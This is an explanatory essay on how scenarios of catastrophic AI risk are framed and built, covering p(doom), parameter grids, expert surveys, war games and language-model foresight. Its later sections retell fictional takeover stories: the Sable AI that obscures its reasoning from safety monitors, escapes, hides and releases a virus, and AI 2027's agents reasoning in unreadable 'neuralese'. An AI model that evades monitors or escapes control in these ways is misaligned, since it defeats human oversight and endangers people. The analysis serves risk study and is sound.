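# How scenarios of catastrophic AI risk are built and framed, and how they affect the public and policymakers

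## What is an AI risk scenario, and what does a framing change in it?

An AI risk scenario is a connected account of how developing or using artificial intelligence might lead to serious harm. Researchers, AI companies, campaigners and government offices write them. In 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and by late 2026 such warnings were appearing in ordinary news coverage.

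This literature has no agreed threshold for "catastrophe". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the word for harm on the order of several million deaths, or for severe disruption of the global order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold at risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. An existential catastrophe is worse because humanity never recovers from it. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent worldwide dictatorship would also count.

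An author warning about catastrophic AI risk can frame the danger from the same technology as human extinction, terrorism, a blunder, or a slow failure that nobody in particular caused.

### Scenario, forecast, threat model, framing

In one invented scenario, by the early 2030s electricity companies in a dozen countries let AI agents from a single supplier balance their grids and have dismissed most of the engineers who could do it by hand. One January, a faulty update makes the agents misread demand. The grids fail together, and two hundred million people lose power for three weeks.

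A scenario has actors, an order of events and an outcome, but no probability attached. Official definitions also leave out probability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures" and puts estimates of their likelihood outside its scope. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, likewise says that a scenario must be coherent and plausible, but that its author does not assign it a likelihood. Writers on AI are less strict, and some attach odds or dates to their stories.

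A forecast about the same danger might give a 2% chance that before 2036 an AI failure cuts off power to at least 100 million people for a week or more. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert predictions were too vague for anyone to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) sums up his remedy as an objective measure plus a deadline. The invented forecast has both, so someone could score it in 2036. But it leaves out why the power fails, which is what a grid operator would most want to know. Harford retells a case from the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, in which a maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power without thinking hard about what form that power would take. Even a correct total could have been of little use to the company if the demand went to laptops and games consoles.

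A threat model sets out the steps by which a particular harm could come about. For the blackout, the steps might be that one supplier wins most of the market, a flawed update passes the supplier's tests, the update reaches every grid within hours, and too few engineers remain to take over. Preventing any one of these steps would make the blackout smaller or stop it from happening. A threat model can also be conditional. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes without argument that power stays spread among many people and institutions, and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. He then asks what could go badly wrong in such a world.

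Some specialists object to the term "threat modeling" because in computer security it implies an attacker. Chin prefers "risk pathway modeling" for that reason, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, mostly keep "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary. Bales's wider sense, which needs no attacker, has the advantage of also covering accidents and institutional failures. Touzet and colleagues argue that decision-makers need estimates to weigh one danger against another, and causal scenarios to tell what the estimates have missed.

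A framing is the choice of which cause, agent, severity and remedy to emphasize. The blackout story could focus on the faulty update, the dismissed engineers or the supplier's hold over the market. Each choice suggests a different culprit and probably a different law.

### Same facts, or different facts

Research on political communication distinguishes two kinds of framing. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) describes equivalence frames as logically equivalent ways of presenting the same information, such as "two-thirds of voters support the policy" and "one-third oppose it". Emphasis frames select different aspects of an issue, such as the moral or the economic consequences of homelessness. Brugman cites a review of framing experiments in which about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames.

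An equivalence frame states the same fact in a different way, as when a forecaster restates a 2% chance of a blackout as a 98% chance of no blackout. AI risk framings seldom work like that. An author who blames saboteurs and one who blames a botched update have selected different facts, and often have described different events. A reader who asks for tighter security after the sabotage story and one who asks for testing rules after the botched update have both drawn sensible conclusions from the different information they received.

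This limits what an experiment on such framings can establish. A difference in how people respond to two logically equivalent sentences could be called a bias, although even there, as Brugman notes, a speaker's choice of wording can reveal what the speaker thinks. But if people respond differently to a bioterrorism story and an extinction story, the difference may come entirely from the content. Some communication scholars want to drop emphasis frames from framing research for roughly this reason. The argument for keeping them is that politicians, journalists and people who warn about AI do use them.

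### Four common framings

In a worst-case framing, the author chooses a scenario for its severity, which does not show how likely it is. The outcome is usually human extinction or permanent loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The blackout would become the first step taken by AI agents that cut the power deliberately and never restore it. The usual argument for considering such cases is that they are irreversible. As Grey and Segerie put it, nobody gets to learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards.

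In a rogue-actor framing, a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to cause mass harm. In this version, a hostile government's hackers feed the grid agents false data in midwinter. The AI may work exactly as designed, so the framing draws attention to who has access to the system and what they want.

In an incompetence framing, catastrophe follows from error, haste or negligence, and nobody intends harm. For example, a supplier skips a round of tests to meet a delivery date. Here the people and organisations are incompetent, but Chin applies the word to the AI model, and separates models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want. A careless company could easily release a very competent model, so it matters whether a writer is describing the company or the model.

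In a near-median structural framing, the outcome is close to the middle of what the author expects, and the harm comes from incentives and institutions rather than from a villain or a single identifiable blunder. In this version, each electricity company has dismissed its engineers because its rivals did so and their prices fell. No regulator wanted to impose costs that neighbouring countries would not. Outages grow longer and more frequent, but no company can afford to return to manual control on its own.

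### Position and cause

The labels classify scenarios in two separate ways. "Worst-case" and "near-median" describe where an outcome falls in the range the author thinks possible, while "rogue-actor", "incompetence" and "structural" describe its cause. Any cause can be combined with either position, as variations on the blackout show.

| Cause | Worst-case version | Near-median version |
|---|---|---|
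| Deliberate misuse | Saboteurs destroy grids worldwide and civilisation never recovers | Criminals hold regional grids to ransom several times a year |
| Error or haste | An untested update sets off a collapse that nobody can reverse | An untested update blacks out a few cities for days |
| Incentives and institutions | Dependence deepens until people can no longer take back control | Staff cuts make outages steadily more common |

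A scenario can therefore have one label for its causes and another for its probability. In Bales's largely structural scenario, disinformation, concentrated wealth, easier access to weapons and other harms worsen one another until they amount to an existential catastrophe. Yet Bales says the aim was not to outline the most probable future. The lack of a single culprit does not make the scenario "near-median", although diffuse causes tend to sound more realistic than dramatic ones.

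Grey and Segerie also sort risks on two dimensions, cause and severity. This is close to the division above, but severity is a property of the outcome, whereas whether an outcome is the median or the worst case depends on who is estimating the probabilities. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 99%, so for him it is the median outcome. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% would consider the same scenario a worst case.

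### Two published classifications, and the word "rogue"

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers into four sources, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI race (structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Malicious use matches the rogue-actor framing, organizational risks come close to incompetence, and the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, is a structural cause. Rogue AIs match none of the three causes in the table. Their danger comes from the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people, and public debate usually presents it in a worst-case framing. This makes it hard to tell whether an audience is reacting to the cause or to the severity.

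The word "rogue" also causes confusion because it is applied to both people and AI. A "rogue actor" is a malicious person or organisation, while a "rogue AI" is a system that has escaped human control. News reports put the two side by side, as in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, where "bad actors" build weapons with AI and "rogue systems" attack infrastructure. A single scenario can also involve both, such as the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, which Hendrycks and colleagues list under malicious use. Keeping "rogue actor" for people and organisations and "loss of control" for AI avoids most of the confusion.

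An older division, from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), adds a third category, structure, to the usual split between misuse and accidents. Misuse means people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, and accidents are AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Structure is the environment and incentives that AI shapes and that shape AI in turn. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the first two categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. They suggest asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have greatly reduced the risk. If not, the cause is probably structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

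Their main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, treating the crash as a technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Whether the cause is called negligence or structural depends partly on whether the analyst stops at the engineers' decision or goes on to consider the pressure they were under.

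Classifications of AI risk differ most in where they place loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues give it its own category, while Grey and Segerie put it mainly under "misalignment", their term for AI systems that pursue goals different from human intentions. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. Readers who see loss of control called a "malfunction" may well think of it as something an engineer can repair.

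### p(doom)

Many public warnings give only a number, with no scenario. The term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", means a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. People often quote it without the deadline a forecast needs, and they mean different things by doom. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) and *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) use it to mean human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses it to mean existential catastrophe, which includes some futures with survivors. Axios notes that some people also count the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The term "x-risk" normally covers existential risk from any source, but the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses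 it only for extinction by AI.

Suppose two researchers both see a 3% chance of extinction and a further 12% chance that people survive but permanently lose control. If one counts only extinction and the other counts both outcomes, the first will report a p(doom) of 3% and the second 15%. Real estimates are also described as covering different outcomes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a range of 10% to 25%, which Wright presents as the odds that AI exterminates humankind and Axios as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

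A forecast's date can also change when someone restates it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him but then restates this as the chance of destruction by 2030, which is about six years too early.

Loose definitions explain only some of the spread in estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% to almost 100%. Harford cites a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. Extinction would include those deaths, so it cannot be more likely. Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high, for a worse outcome and an earlier deadline, so different definitions cannot explain the gap.

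Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, to find the source of such disagreement. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried respondents knew the least about concepts from AI safety research. This may be because arguments about AI risk persuade the people who read them, or equally because worried people are more likely to read them.

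People who quote a p(doom) may regard it as little more than a hunch. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks who has given 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are reporting a "gut feeling". The public may take the number to be more rigorous than that. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that most probabilities people meet in daily life, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, come from a well-understood procedure. When a researcher at an AI company says 20%, listeners can reasonably assume that a similar procedure produced the number.

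## How do researchers build scenarios of advanced AI?

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, an American think tank with close military ties, helped to pioneer scenario analysis in the 1960s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous. Shell's planners wrote a few contrasting stories about the future of oil and asked what the company would do in each. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) credits scenario planning with helping Shell to do much better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis, and accounts of that success spread the technique to other businesses. One company's success is weak evidence that the technique works, since firms whose scenarios didn't help them had less reason to write about it.

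Researchers turned to scenarios partly because attempts to predict AI progress had gone badly. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, and a large survey in which AI experts' answers changed with the wording of the questions. Even without a reliable forecast, planners can use several scenarios to check whether a policy would work in more than one future.

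### Combining parameters

In morphological analysis, planners list the most important uncertain features of the future, called parameters, and give each one a few possible values. They form every combination of those values, remove the ones that make no sense, and write up a small, varied selection of the rest.

Convergence Analysis gives an example with two parameters. One is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The other is how hard it will be to make such a system safe. If each parameter has three possible values, there are nine combinations. Adding a third parameter with three values, such as who controls the strongest systems, brings the total to 27.

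| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | Not in sight; in about 20 years; in about 5 years |
| Making it safe | Easy; fairly hard; very hard |
| Control of the strongest AI | One developer; a few rivals; anyone who downloads it |

The planner then removes combinations that are redundant or implausible. If AGI is not in sight, the difficulty of making it safe doesn't affect the story, so those nine combinations reduce to three. The one with a lone leader is implausible because rivals would have time to catch up, so two remain. For AGI within five years, the planner might decide that no company would give away something so expensive so soon, and remove the three combinations in which anyone can download it. The planner keeps all nine combinations with AGI in about 20 years. That leaves 17 combinations (2 + 6 + 9), and the planner might write up four or five that differ as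 much as possible.

A scenario planner may guess, based on companies' business strategy, that none of them will offer human-level AI as a free download within five years. That guess also rules out any scenario in which a terrorist or other rogue actor downloads it in that time.

Ten parameters with five values each produce 9,765,625 combinations, too many for planners to review one by one. Planners instead check pairs of values and discard every combination that contains an impossible pair. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 25 pairs of values, so this takes 1,125 judgements. The method misses contradictions that appear only when three or more values are combined.

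Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason directly about four to six parameters at most. Hua and Belfield, who studied how well EU competition law would cope with different kinds of AI development, had 486 combinations and assessed most parameters one at a time, which misses how the parameters interact. Judged alone, AGI in five years may look worse than AGI in twenty, but sooner could be better if safety turns out to be easy and the benefits are large. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters of answers. Those scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts, and doubts about such forecasts were one reason for turning to scenarios.

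*The future of AI*, which the think tank Centre for Future Generations published in July 2025, is a well-documented example. The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research, then dropped those that mostly drove the others or followed from them. Each of the nine that remained is a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, "Automated AI R&D" counts as a yes if AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and "clear front-runner" does if one developer is at least a year ahead. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers.

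The Centre for Future Generations discarded arms races between the United States and China in worlds without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. It also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without large-scale misuse. It says it did so because it considered misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such futures are unlikely. Readers who see powerful open-weight models only in scenarios with large-scale misuse could easily mistake this choice for a finding that such models lead to misuse. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of the grid, or 128 combinations.

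The cut from 25 parameters to nine had a similar effect. It removed job losses, which were treated as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, and public backlash, which was treated as one of the influences on whether countries sign a treaty. Both can still appear in the stories, but neither was among the questions that defined the grid. The absence of job losses from the grid is a large omission for a reader worried mainly about work.

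The researchers grouped the surviving combinations into about ten types, drafted each as a year-by-year story, and took comments from 20 outside experts. They chose people from universities, civil society and government, and avoided anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The draft arms-race story ended in acute conflict, but reviewers argued that rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings.

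The finished set has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff), each with two endings. In Plateau, good training data runs short and investors lose interest. In 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, bets on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI shares collapse and people spend a few fairly calm years learning to use modest tools. If the run succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A research collective breaks that model's safeguards in December 2027, and hackers overwhelm small businesses and local governments.

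The team considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to engage with every possibility, not just the most likely ones. As a result, nobody can tell whether the ten endings cover most of what might happen or only a small part of it. A tidy spread can look like complete coverage, and this is probably the most common way parameter methods mislead readers.

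### Writing a single path

Other scenarios describe only one future. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, written in 2021, gives a detailed timeline covering growth in computing power, technical breakthroughs and institutional incentives. Kokotajlo later worked on the better-known *AI 2027*.

Researchers can build a scenario by starting from current trends, such as benchmark scores, chip production and the size of training runs. They write down the most plausible next development, treat it as having happened, and ask what would most plausibly follow. When one decision could greatly change the outcome, such as a committee's vote on whether to shut down a suspect system, they can split the story and follow both branches. The events in each scenario must be consistent with one another. If a company trains a giant model in 2028, for example, somebody must have paid for the data centre,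 supplied the electricity and made the chips by then.

An early mistake in a scenario undermines everything that depends on it. The format also makes it easy for a reader to find one implausible step and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The author then defends the step, and the two may argue at length about a detail that neither knows much about.

A writer who always picks the most likely next event can end up with an unlikely overall scenario. Suppose the chance of a major AI accident is 30% in each of the next five years, independently. An accident is unlikely in any given year, so the writer describes five years without one. But the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 83%. A careful author will notice this and include an accident, but must then choose a year, a company and a cause, and any particular choice will probably be wrong. So a single-path forecast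 may not be close to the median, even if its author tried to be realistic at every step.

### Working backwards from a failure

An analyst can also start with the catastrophe and work backward, asking at each step what must have happened just before. For the blackout in the previous section, the analyst would start from the three weeks without power and ask why nobody could run the grids by hand, then why so many grids failed at once. The analyst continues until reaching conditions that exist today or could exist soon, then looks for the one that would be easiest to prevent.

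*Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Clarke and colleagues, is a large map that an analyst could read in this way. Its 26 parameters, each with its own sub-parameters, affect the probability of an existential catastrophe either directly or through one another. Convergence Analysis likes that the map shows a strategy's effect as a change to a particular parameter. It also calls the approach fragile, because a great deal of work has to be right at the start and a diagram of causes is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

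When the ending is fixed in advance, an ingenious analyst can find some route to almost any disaster, so finding one is little evidence of how likely the disaster is. The analyst may also stop at the first route that works and overlook easier ones. Some endings are also less final than they sound. Convergence Analysis notes that a massive cyberattack or an AI-triggered market crash would not directly threaten humanity's future, though either might leave society less able to deal with the next threat, or shock it into preparing.

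Researchers can also use this procedure starting from a good ending. Writers on AI governance call an account of how humanity avoids existential catastrophe a "theory of victory", and they have published far fewer of these than accounts of disaster. Convergence Analysis suspects that theories of victory would be more useful, because planning to reach one outcome is easier than planning to avoid many. It adds that a good ending has to last. If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is still about 63%.

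### Asking experts

The Delphi method, another technique from RAND, surveys experts without letting the most senior or most talkative one dominate. The experts answer separately, read the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Scenario writers can use the resulting judgements to decide which scenarios are worth writing.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such exercise on AI risk from September to November 2025 and reported it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The 24 risks ranged from privacy violations to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They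 did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and organisations take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%. This category covers AI systems capable of things like deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Weapons and cyberattacks, where people deliberately use AI as a tool, followed at 21%. Concentration of power was at 18%, and competitive dynamics, races that push developers to release unsafe systems, were at 16.6%.

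Pragmatic measures lowered every figure, but unevenly. The figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while those for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks each fell to 12%. Environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. The experts had only a one-sentence description of these measures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

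These percentages are startling partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the 18-out-of-24 figure in its opening list of takeaways but defines "catastrophic" only further down. In forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

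The percentages also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against that kind of inference. They didn't ask about the combined probability, and the outcomes are probably correlated, since a single disaster could count under several headings.

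The panel may also have leaned towards alarm. Some members volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Domain experts also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Experts rated only the risks they knew, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. More rounds might not have produced agreement. Convergence Analysis describes an earlier tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, debated extinction risk from AI for months without converging.

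The experts differed most sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They agreed much more about who is most vulnerable (AI users and the general public) and who bears the main responsibility (governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI).

### Playing the future out

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin (2024) reviews the available methods and finds shortcomings in most of them. According to Avin, novelists and film-makers favour extremes because they have to entertain. They also like to give AI a body, so audiences picture robots when it might be better to picture algorithms and networks. Experts writing alone bring deep knowledge but predict poorly. Surveys record what people believe but not why. Avin argues for more role-play that is realistic, draws on data and involves people from many backgrounds, because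 it can combine the other methods and reach a wider audience.

Avin then helped to build such a game, called Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version and the lessons from its first 30 sessions. Players play governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team decides what to research, whom to spy on and which agreements to sign, and facilitators work out the consequences.

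Gruetzemacher and colleagues report what the three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, or nearly 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Espionage was widespread, and players very often stole AI models or the secrets behind them. Companies usually sided with their home governments. They told those governments how much they cared about safety but often neglected it in private. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and races often ended when the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which players rarely managed unless a government imposed it.

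Running the games also made the facilitators more worried about direct military conflict over AI. They became more willing to accept China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

These findings need careful interpretation as evidence about the real world. The designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race, so it is unsurprising that races keep breaking out. They also wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, which gives facilitators a reason to remember the games that went wrong. The findings rest on those facilitators' recollections, although an outside specialist led the questioning. The players' behaviour is more informative because they had some choice about whether to cheat, but people playing a president face none of a president's consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled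 to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

### Handing the work to language models

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of workshop participants. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do an exercise called the Futures Wheel. A participant writes a new technology in the middle of a page and asks what would happen next, then asks the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds.

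The team chose four products: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that connects people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, worked on each product separately. For balance, the team gave each agent an attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", because in a trial without these attitudes more than 90% of the consequences in the final round were risks. The agents then sorted their answers into risks and benefits, and another model removed the duplicates. The team ran the whole process 30 times for each product.

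A run produced 86 consequences on average for the toy and 110 for the griefbot, which amounted to 27 and 47 distinct risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the same kind of exercise, some of them with AI help. Without AI help, the experts produced 7 to 17 risks for each product and the laypeople 14 to 20. With it, the experts produced 23 to 32, about as many as the agents.

The kinds of risk differed more than the totals. Specialists rated 93% of the agents' risks as systemic, meaning that the harm would spread widely through society. Of the risks that people working without AI came up with, 12% to 43% were rated systemic, except in one small set where all of them were. Raters judged the people's risks less original, but more likely to happen and more severe. Different panels rated the agents' and people's risks, so small differences between the ratings mean little. The agents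 also had an advantage on the systemic measure, because their instructions defined systemic consequences and told them to produce some.

Agents wrote about "regulatory fragmentation" and "compliance costs" and presented danger as institutional failure, whereas laypeople wrote "People could die". Seven senior specialists then read the agents' lists for the three less established products and added 19 missing risks. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused and nobody else ever heard of it. None of the agents' risks concerned the environment. Fröhling and colleagues add that language models extrapolate from past text and so tend to rearrange familiar worries, which seriously limits their use for finding new dangers.

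None of this work tested scenarios of global catastrophe, and a scenario about a talking toy is very different from one about loss of control. The team also chose a small, cheap model, and stronger ones might do better. But in a short comparison, the larger GPT-5 produced more consequences with the same bias, listing many social effects and very few environmental ones.

### Which framings each method favours

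A scenario-building method can lead its users to a particular framing before they start writing. The evidence for this is uneven. Fröhling and colleagues compared people to agents on one task, but much of the other evidence is inferred from how the methods work and from single projects.

| Method | Framing it tends to produce | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Combining parameters | Structural, plus rogue actors where the planners keep them in | Documented for the Centre for Future Generations; inference for other projects |
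| Single path | Whatever cause the author thinks likeliest, with too few accidents | Inference from the arithmetic of likeliest steps |
| Working backwards | Worst-case | Inference; authors could start from a milder failure |
| Expert elicitation | A mixture, perhaps tilted towards weapons and cyberattacks | Rankings from Saeri and colleagues; the tilt is their suspicion |
| Role-play | Structural, as a race between states and companies | Facilitators' reports from a game about races |
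| Language-model agents | Structural, in managerial language | Observed for four consumer products |

Parameters suit structural stories because planners choose factors such as the number of competitors, the state of international relations and whether there is a treaty. An individual's motives are hard to turn into a yes-or-no question. Saeri and colleagues suspect that respondents to expert surveys can picture a security disaster meeting the threshold more easily than a slow social change, which would raise the scores for weapons and cyberattacks. Even so, two structural risks, the concentration of power and competitive dynamics, scored almost as high.

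No method reliably produces the incompetence framing, though this too is an inference. Any particular blunder is improbable, so an author writing a single path leaves it out. In a role-play, players choose their actions and nobody chooses to make a mistake, so a facilitator has to introduce one. The 24 risks in the Delphi study include unreliable AI and inadequate regulation, but have no separate entry for a careless developer. Working backwards is the method most likely to produce a scenario involving carelessness, because an analyst who starts from a blackout and keeps asking why it happened may well conclude that somebody skipped a test.

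## What does a worst-case scenario show, and what does it leave out?

People who worry about unlikely catastrophes usually defend that worry by calculating the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills everyone this century. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8.2 million lives, roughly the population of New York City.

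Suppose some safety measures would lower that chance by a tenth, from 0.10% to 0.09%. They would save 820,000 lives in expectation. If they cost a trillion dollars, that is about $1.2 million per life. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a government could think extinction very unlikely and still have good reason to spend a trillion dollars on preventing it.

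Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and some philosophers count those lives as part of the loss. If ten million billion people might otherwise live, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected loss of ten million lives. By this reasoning, anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can argue for almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". The case for precaution is much stronger when there is an independent reason to put the probability near one in a thousand. A worst-case scenario can't provide that reason because it is chosen for its severity.

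The calculation should also include the harm that precautions might do. People who write worst-case scenarios seldom write one for the precautions they recommend. For example, a pause in AI development could easily do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 0.02 points.

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues more modestly that the bar for investigating a possible catastrophe should be low, because dismissing a real danger does far more harm than investigating an imaginary one. Suppose a $100 million research programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the extinction above, which itself has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The programme would save 8,200 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. Price adds that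 scientists who take strange ideas seriously risk their reputations, so they probably investigate too few of them. These arguments support research into extinction by AI, but not a ban on building AI, which would cost far more than a research programme if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

### The Sable story

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about how a superintelligence might kill everyone.

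In one scenario, a company called Galvanic trains a model named Sable. It has long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic lets it work on hard mathematics problems in one enormous run. Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis* recounts how Sable changes its style of thought until the safety monitors no longer recognise what it is doing, and realises that escaping would help it achieve its goals.

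Galvanic doesn't notice. Sable gets a copy of itself onto computers outside the company's control, where it raises money, rents more machines and recruits human helpers. It still depends on human labour, so it can't simply kill everyone. Instead it arranges the release of a virus that leaves many survivors with cancer. People desperate for treatments give AI more computing power and laboratories, and robots take over the work of the sick and the dead. Sable then makes itself far more intelligent and no longer needs people, and nobody survives.

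The ending depends on at least six assumptions:

- Sable is far enough ahead that no other AI can expose or oppose it.
- Training gives it aims that Galvanic did not intend, and later training does not remove them.
- Nobody can read its reasoning well enough to notice a plan.
- It can escape, pay its way and stay hidden while it is still weak enough to stop.
- It can design a dangerous virus and get somebody to make it.
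- It can eventually replace all the human work it relies on.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they chose the scenario's setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They also defend as partly realistic the assumption that no other AI is as capable as Sable, the AI in the story. Some of the scenario's assumptions may be unnecessary. The video channel AI in Context left out Sable's long-term memory and parallel scaling when it retold the story, explaining in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

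Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome but not about how it would happen, much as a chess novice can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing the moves. Showing that the cancer virus wouldn't work would therefore weaken their illustration but not their main argument, which they make elsewhere in the book. Because they don't commit to a particular sequence of events, their main claim is also hard to test before it is too late. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is on the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

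### The chain of agents in *AI 2027*

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each AI model to help build the next. Unlike the Sable story, it has dates and numbers that readers can check.

By early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 50% faster. In January 2027, Agent-2 brings that research to three times its normal pace, and Chinese spies steal a copy of Agent-2 the next month. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a better and faster programmer than any human. Agent-3 reasons partly in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read. By September there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

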